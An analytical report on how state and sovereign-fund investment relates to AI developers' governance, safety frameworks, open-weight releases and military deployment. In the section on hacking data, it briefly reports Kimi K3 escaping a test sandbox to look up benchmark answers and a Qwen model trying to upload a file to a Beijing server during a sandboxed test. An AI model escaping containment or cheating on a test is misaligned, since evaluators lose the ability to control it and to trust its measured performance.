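| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by seven founders | None | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |

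Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. State funds probably hold Class A shares, since Class N shares are mostly for business partners.

A fund that owned 1 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares would cast about 0.5 percent of the votes. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can outvote all Class A holders combined. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their shares are voted in the same proportions as the public's, and the fund's stake then counts for 1 percent of all votes. The trust would still elect most of the directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, a power that outside investors do not have.

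Investors had slightly more influence before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of voting preferred shares elected one of seven directors and the trust elected four. Some share issues would trigger protections against dilution unless the investors' director approved them, and an unpublished investors' agreement probably gave that director other powers. Venture investors usually lose such rights when a company lists, as Zhipu's did. Nobody has published a separate agreement between Anthropic and a state fund.

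The founders' control also creates a risk for other shareholders. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they have roughly 9 percent of the profits and just over half the votes. By Bebchuk and colleagues' formula, they gain from any decision that costs the company up to nearly ten times their private benefit. They have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would widen the gap between their votes and their share of the profits. Their majority lets them outvote a state that wants weaker safety testing, but also a shareholder that wants more testing.

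### US review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government agencies, led by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments for threats to national security. The president can block or undo a deal on its advice. CFIUS originally reviewed only deals that gave a foreigner control of a company. A 2018 law extended its reach to small stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor also gets one of the following:

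- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member;
- a say in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

An investor that is at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government must notify CFIUS before acquiring 25 percent or more of the votes in certain US companies. No known Gulf or Singaporean stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI comes near that share of the votes.

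Because these rights trigger the review, both sides have good reason to leave them out. While G42's investment in the chipmaker Cerebras was under scrutiny, for example, the companies agreed that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that it had clearance. US officials have been stricter in at least one other case, reportedly making Prosperity7, a venture fund backed by Aramco, sell its shares in the AI chip start-up Rain in 2023.

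CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined the purchases in the table or imposed conditions. Its reviews also cover only some of the concerns about these investors. It would look for leaks of American technology or data, but would have little reason to object if an investor persuaded a developer to make its chatbot less critical of the investor's government.

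### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic first had to decide whether to accept Gulf investors in 2024, when bankruptcy administrators for the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were selling FTX's stake in Anthropic to repay customers. FTX had bought about 8 percent of the company in 2021 for 500 million dollars. Sovereign wealth funds were interested, but Anthropic ruled out Saudi money because of national security concerns, according to a CNBC report relayed in PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. The founders had the right to reject buyers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* notes. A company linked to Mubadala bought the largest block, so Anthropic's objection was evidently to Saudi Arabia and not to every Gulf state. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors.

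In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a message obtained by the magazine Wired that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025), Amodei estimated that the Middle East had at least 100 billion dollars to invest and thought it would be much harder to keep up with the leading developers without that money. He wrote that he would have preferred the whole industry to abstain, but since rivals had not, Anthropic would be at a disadvantage if it abstained alone.

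Amodei thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. By contrast, he argued that a "purely financial" investment would give the investor a profit but no leverage. He admitted that the investment would enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

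QIA invested less than two months later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. MGX co-led the Series G round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026), and invested again in May. Fortune (2026) lists sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers, but none from Saudi Arabia.

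The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) gives the fullest version of the critics' case. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. The same month it sold more shares to MGX, whose owner is a monarchy without elections or a free press. News reports and researchers have linked MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, to the hacking of dissidents' phones. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's argument look like a cynical policy position. Anthropic declined to comment. In his message a year earlier, Amodei had dismissed the charge of hypocrisy as a communications problem caused by commentators who did not understand the substance.

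The distinction between money and machines addresses part of this criticism, since a small shareholder does not acquire Anthropic's models or chips, but it does not address the complaint about profit. After dilution from Series H and the listing, each $1 billion that MGX invested in February was worth about $3.5 billion in November. Abu Dhabi can spend that gain on chips or surveillance. The Intercept concedes that the stake is probably small and the influence limited, so its case is mainly about whom Anthropic enriches.

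### The next cheque

Amodei worried that an investor with no formal rights might still have influence if the company hoped it would invest again. He wrote that this implicit promise of future funding could give Gulf states "some soft power". He also thought the largest sums might be hard to get unless the company agreed to further terms.

An investor has this power only if it is hard to replace. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion in the fifteen weeks between Series G and Series H, which suggests it had more willing investors than it needed. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. The listing added another $81 billion.

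Anthropic still needs a great deal of money, and no single fund can supply much of it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. If MGX spent its entire yearly deal budget on Anthropic, it would cover a little over 1 percent of those commitments. Anthropic therefore depends on investors in general, who are more likely to share a desire for revenue growth than any goal specific to Abu Dhabi or Qatar.

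Now that anyone can buy the shares on Nasdaq, a fund's threat to stay away matters less. But Anthropic can no longer turn a buyer away, as it did in 2024, and PIF could now buy Class A shares without asking. The founders could always outvote a state that did so, and CFIUS could still intervene if the state sought more than a vote.

### Money tied to data centres

A data centre in the investor's country gives its government a kind of control that shares do not, because the machines use local electricity and are subject to local law. OpenAI's dealings with Abu Dhabi involve both shares and a data centre. MGX bought shares in OpenAI in October 2024 and in January 2025 joined it in Stargate, a plan to build data centres in the United States. In May 2025 the partners announced Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI. OpenAI also said that the UAE would be the first country to make ChatGPT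 available nationwide.

xAI and Humain did things in the opposite order. In November 2025 they announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and plans to use xAI's Grok models across the country. Humain invested its 3 billion dollars a few months later. The investment therefore cannot have caused the data-centre deal, though both sides may have had the investment in mind when they agreed to it.

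US policy encouraged these packages. In May 2025 Donald Trump took technology executives, including Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, to the Gulf. He withdrew the previous administration's detailed chip export controls on the day he landed in Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Kurko notes that nobody from Anthropic went on the trip.

Anthropic's first Gulf round suggests that investors do not always require a local data centre when they buy shares. QIA said the money would go towards meeting business demand, safety research and international expansion, and did not mention a data centre in Qatar. A company can also build in the Gulf without needing Gulf capital, as Microsoft is doing in the UAE. Shares and data centres often come together, but the host government's leverage over the developer comes from the data centre, and the government would keep the same leverage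 if it sold its shares.

### Looking for a decision

There appears to be no documented case of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI dropping a safety test, or delaying or hurrying a release, because a Gulf or Singaporean investor asked. Few people could document one, since the investors' agreements and most conversations with them are private.

OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, after keeping its leading language models closed for years. DeepSeek's success that January explains the change better than any influence from MGX, which had first invested in OpenAI ten months before the release. DeepSeek's success is the better explanation for similar changes at Zhipu and Baidu too. MGX also invested in Anthropic, which kept its weights closed.

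The clearest candidates for investor influence concern deployment. The nationwide plans for ChatGPT in the UAE and Grok in Saudi Arabia each gave a state investor something it wanted, but they also gave the developers many new users, which the developers would have wanted from any country. In September 2025, the same week it announced QIA's investment, Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled by owners in unsupported countries such as China. Gulf customers were unaffected, but Anthropic already served them, so the rule gave them nothing new. The Intercept found internet records indicating that staff at G42 and MGX can use Anthropic's tools, as employees of many companies can.

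By contrast, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed military uses of Anthropic's models in early 2026, the Pentagon was a customer and part of the government that regulates Anthropic, but not a shareholder. It made its demands openly enough for newspapers to follow them.

Soft power of the kind Amodei described would be harder to see, because it would mostly consist of things a company refrained from doing. Before QIA and MGX invested in Anthropic, Amodei opposed putting key AI hardware in the hands of authoritarian governments. The company's policy paper of May 2026 concentrates on China and, as The Intercept complains, leaves out Abu Dhabi. This contrast is the nearest thing to evidence of an effect, but it is weak, because a paper about competition with China would probably leave out the UAE anyway, as an American partner whose own models are far behind. It would be much stronger evidence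 if Anthropic campaigned against chip sales to China but stayed silent on a comparable sale to the Gulf that it would once have opposed.

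## Do state-backed developers differ on safety, openness and deployment?

Comparing many firms might show whether state investors change how developers behave, even where nobody can trace a particular decision to a shareholder. The table covers nine developers that a state founded or invested in, followed by three comparison firms in which states own very little: Alibaba, the American company Meta and the French company Mistral. The "main lever" is the state's strongest means of influence, whether or not it comes from shares.

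| Developer | State share of equity | State votes | Main lever | Safety framework | Open weights | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain | 98.8% | All | Head of government chairs it | None | Small ALLaM only | Aramco, data-centre tenants, Saudi public |
| TII | Government body | No shares | Budget and appointments | Promised, unpublished | Yes | Researchers and software developers |
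| G42 | Undisclosed | Majority of the board | Officials on the board | Published | Jais, K2 Think | Abu Dhabi government, cloud clients |
| Zhipu | About 15% (local governments) | About 9% | Fund contracts, regulation | Promised, unpublished | Yes | Chinese companies and public bodies |
| DeepSeek | About 5% | About 0.4% | Regulation, chip policy | None | Yes | Chatbot users, software developers |
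| Moonshot | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Regulation | None | Yes | Chatbot users, software developers |
| Anthropic | Undisclosed, small | Small minority | Future funding | Published | No | Businesses |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed, small | None over the board | Data-centre site in the UAE | Published | Two models from 2025 | Consumers and businesses |
| xAI | Undisclosed, through SpaceX | Small minority | Data-centre site in Saudi Arabia | Published | Older models | Users of X, businesses, US agencies |
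| Alibaba | 1% of one subsidiary | One director there | Regulation | None | Many, but not Qwen4-Max | Cloud clients, consumers |
| Meta | Small passive stakes | Founder outvotes them | US law | Published | Llama models | Users of its social networks |
| Mistral | Undisclosed, small | Undisclosed | Government contracts | Promised, unpublished | Many | European companies and governments |

Even the comparison firms have some state money in them, so by the widest definition all twelve developers are state-backed. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds small stakes in most large listed companies, including Meta, and the French state investment bank Bpifrance has invested in Mistral. It is more useful to compare firms such as Humain, where the state appoints the board, with firms such as Meta, where a state is an ordinary shareholder.

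### Outside safety scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent outside grading that includes Chinese developers. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They used documents, benchmark results and press reports published up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then gave letter grades in the areas they know, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

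| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

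Zhipu and Alibaba are the most useful pair to compare. They answer to the same regulators and face the same American limits on chips, but local governments own about 15 percent of Zhipu, while the state's known stake in Alibaba is 1 percent of a subsidiary. Their scores differ by a hundredth of a point. The match is imperfect because Alibaba is much larger and Zhipu answered the questionnaire, which gave the reviewers more to credit. Without those answers Zhipu might have scored a little lower, but there is little sign here that its shareholders made it more careful or more reckless.

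DeepSeek's score of 0.47 does not show whether its new state shareholder, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, has influenced the company, because the institute stopped collecting evidence in the same month that the fund bought its first shares.

Regulation explains some of the Chinese scores. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each area, so that they would not penalise firms for leaving to the state what American companies put in voluntary policies. It told Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in identical words, that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment and not independent leadership on safety. One reviewer called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". Regulation does not explain everything, though. Mistral came last even though it operates under the European Union's AI Act and has signed the EU's code of practice for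 general-purpose models.

The founders' stated views are no better a predictor. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. No leader of the other eight companies signed. Zhipu still received an F for existential safety, as did xAI, whose founder has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade.

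Market position fits the grades best, because the three highest scores belong to companies with some of the strongest models. They can afford large safety teams, and regulators, journalists and business customers examine them more closely. But xAI also competes near the frontier, and its grade fell to an F.

The index omits G42, TII and Humain, the developers over which states have the most control, which is a serious gap for judging state ownership. The institute left them out because it chose companies mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026. It also has to rely on companies' own statements and cannot check, for example, how well any of them protects its model weights from theft.

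Chinese developers publish few safety test results, with or without state shareholders. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu, released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, nine of them by launch day. The companies averaged 95 releases each, so the count must include many minor models that few developers anywhere would document. But a company with that many releases would have exceeded the total of 31 on its own by publishing results for half of them, so no large Chinese developer published results routinely.

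### Who kept the Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations made frontier safety commitments in Seoul, and four more have since signed them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral from France and TII from Abu Dhabi. Zhipu and Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

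Three signatories have a home government that controls them or owns more than a tenth of them: G42, TII and Zhipu. Only G42 published a framework, a rate of one in three compared with eleven in seventeen for the rest. That looks like a large difference, but it is weak evidence. Suppose that ownership made no difference, and someone drew three names at random from the twenty, of which twelve had published and eight had not. The chance that at most one of the three had published is

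$$\frac{\binom{8}{3}+\binom{12}{1}\binom{8}{2}}{\binom{20}{3}} = \frac{56+336}{1140} \approx 0.34.$$

A gap this wide would occur by chance about a third of the time. It also depends on which firms count as state-backed. South Korea's public pension fund is the largest shareholder in Naver, which published a framework, and counting Naver as state-backed would raise the share of state-backed developers with a published framework to two in four.

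The signatories differ more clearly by home country. Nine of the eleven American signatories published frameworks, and none of the three Chinese ones did. If three signatories were drawn at random, the chance that none had published would be about 5 percent, but that figure overstates the evidence because the pattern was noticed only after looking at the list. Local governments were investing in Zhipu around the time of the February 2025 deadline, whereas 01.AI and MiniMax were mainly privately owned. All three broke the promise to publish, so state shareholders are not needed to explain Zhipu's failure. Chinese firms could instead sign their own industry's commitments, which did not require them to publish thresholds.

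If the prospect of American chips is why G42 kept its promise while TII did not, the same reasoning fits Zhipu. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List a month before the deadline, so the company had little to gain there by publishing, since a government can use chip exports to reward safety work only if it is willing to sell the chips.

G42's written framework also scores well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 scored 24 percent, behind Anthropic (34) and OpenAI (33) and ahead of Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). The median was 18 percent. G42 came second on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. However, the study discloses that SaferAI, the nonprofit that produced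 the scores, helped G42 write its framework, so the framework was likely to do well by SaferAI's standards.

METR's comparison is less exposed to that problem because it only records whether a framework contains each of nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. The six frameworks that contain all nine are those of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which has invested in G42. Microsoft's framework also covers models that act autonomously or carry out AI research, but G42's does not.

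A published framework is weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds, in July 2025 and left them out of the final framework, published in August.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, the same month Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led the company's $30 billion funding round. Competition is a simpler explanation than investor influence, because Google and Meta also retreated with no such round to close, and some of the companies made their pauses depend on what competitors do.

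### Less hacking data

Two Chinese developers have recently made their models worse at something on purpose. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August 2026, when it escaped from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports what this did to scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

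| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The score rose by about 48 points from K3, and would have risen by about 57 without the cut. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

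The method suits open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can discard a filter that runs alongside it, as with DeepSeek's R1, but cannot so easily restore knowledge the model never acquired. A skilled user could still train some of it back in.

State ownership does not distinguish the AI developers that limited their models' hacking ability from those that did not. By October 2026 the National AI Industry Investment Fund owned shares in both Moonshot and DeepSeek. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability, but DeepSeek does not appear to have announced anything similar for V4.1 Flash, released in September. Alibaba, in which the fund has no known stake, took a similar step about three weeks after Moonshot. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), Alibaba kept training data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, but removed data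 meant to improve attacks. It also added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Moonshot and Alibaba had both recently been embarrassed. In July, a month before the sandbox escape, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In October the Canadian developer Cohere reported that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Both companies want foreign users, who may be put off by such reports. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also links Moonshot's decision to wider fears about AI-powered attacks.

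Chinese regulators were taking more interest in safety at the same time. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led test for Chinese models that began in July 2026. The risks it officially targets, such as leaked data and invented facts, are not the ones Moonshot addressed. Regulators may have asked companies for more in private. If so, the state was acting as a regulator rather than a shareholder, since Alibaba responded in much the same way as a company that has the AI fund as a shareholder.

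### Who gives the weights away

Alibaba changed its approach to openness in 2026 with no known change in its owners. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its strongest model at the time, then in November it launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed. But according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max was the first of Alibaba's "Max" models with open weights, so closing Qwen4-Max was a return to its earlier practice, and Alibaba still plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

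Comparisons like this one, between one firm at two dates or two firms with the same kind of owner, hold more factors constant than a ranking of all twelve firms would.

| Comparison | Much the same | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII and Humain | State control, Gulf location, models behind the frontier | TII does research; Humain runs a chatbot | TII publishes large models; Humain keeps its best one closed |
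| Alibaba, August and November 2026 | Owners, regulators, chip limits | Model and commercial plans | Open, then closed |
| DeepSeek, before and after June 2026 | Founder in control, regulators, chip limits | State and private investors | Open both times |
| Moonshot and Alibaba, autumn 2026 | Regulators, chip limits | AI fund's stake; Alibaba's large cloud business | Moonshot open; Alibaba closed |

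Ownership could explain only the last row, where Moonshot, which has the AI fund as a shareholder, is the open firm. But Moonshot was publishing weights before the fund invested. In the first row, state control led to both openness and secrecy, so there is no simple rule that it leads to one or the other.

Alibaba changed course in three months under the same rules, so regulation cannot explain the change unless officials intervened privately. Regulation might matter later, because Beijing already controls exports of recommendation technology and could treat the weights of a strong model the same way.

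A shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to publish its model's weights. A company that cannot buy enough chips to serve everyone who wants its model gives up little by letting others run the model on their own. This explanation fits DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba owns one of China's largest cloud businesses and can serve customers itself. It does not fit Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models while owning enormous numbers of chips.

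In China this autumn, the open model Kimi K3.1 was stronger than Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max, contrary to the usual account that market leaders keep their models closed while challengers give theirs away to win users. Stan reports that Alibaba's own charts show Kimi K3.1 scoring 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Qwen4-Max scoring 48.5. Qwen4-Max came first in four of the sixteen benchmarks Alibaba published. A developer's decision to keep a model closed may depend more on having something to sell alongside it than on having the best model. Alibaba charges 1.50 dollars per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) and offers Qwen4-Max through its own office and coding apps.

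Founders seem to influence openness most where they control the votes. Liang Wenfeng has kept DeepSeek's models open through two funding rounds and a change in shareholders, and nobody could have outvoted him. At Alibaba, a large listed company with many lines of business, the founders' views would explain much less of the company's policy on open models.

This evidence cannot settle whether state ownership explains the differences between developers. There are five possible explanations, including ownership, and only a dozen developers, most of which differ in several ways at once. Chinese regulation, the chip shortage and distance from the frontier nearly always occur together, so comparing a Chinese firm with an American one cannot separate their effects. Comparing Chinese firms with one another can isolate the effect of ownership, but there are few of them, and the size of the AI fund's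 stake in Moonshot is still unknown.

### Soldiers, police and other state customers

Governments rarely need to own shares in an AI developer to buy its services. In most of the military dealings collected by the Future of Life Institute, the government buying the service had no known stake in the company. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and later to several allied countries. Mistral has worked with the armed forces of France, Luxembourg and Singapore, and defence provides 10 to 15 percent of its revenue. Singapore has no known stake in Mistral, but its defence ministry obtained a version of the company's models that runs on computers cut off from the internet.

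MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, yet those companies' known military contracts serve the American government. The evidence suggests that home-country politics explains which military a developer works for better than share ownership does.

The Chinese cases are harder to judge because the companies dispute the claims or do not comment. The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled an autonomous military vehicle running on DeepSeek's technology in February 2025, and Chinese military hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by March, both more than a year before any state body owned shares in the company. An American official alleged that year that DeepSeek's help to the military went beyond its open models, and DeepSeek did not respond. American officials have made similar claims about Alibaba, which called them "completely false", and Zhipu, which also denies them. DeepSeek had no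 state shareholder at the time, Alibaba has a subsidiary with a 1 percent state stake, and city governments own about 15 percent of Zhipu.

The sharpest contrast in deployment is between Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies with largely the same outside shareholders. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company lost the contract. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously kept for foreign organisations, and ordered its commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days. Two days after Amodei's public refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. After criticism, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

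MGX and Temasek own shares in both companies, which also have the same regulator, good access to chips and models of similar strength. The most obvious remaining difference is who ran the companies and what those leaders were willing to lose. Anthropic also sells mostly to businesses, some of which may have valued its refusal, so commercial interest may have made it easier to act on principle.

Content limits also differ by country, since China's filing tests apply to every public chatbot there, whoever owns it. Nobody has yet put the same political questions to chatbots chosen to differ only in ownership.

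State control could matter most when the police or a security agency is the customer. OpenAI's surveillance clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals", not Emiratis or Saudis. G42 and Humain do not appear to have published comparable limits on work for their own governments. If Abu Dhabi's security services asked G42 for something like what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, the request would reach a board chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft could object under its contract, but nobody at G42 could refuse the chairman as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon.

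A developer that publishes its weights gives up much of its power to refuse users, whoever its shareholders are. Norinco could download DeepSeek's models without a contract and use them for any purpose under the licence.
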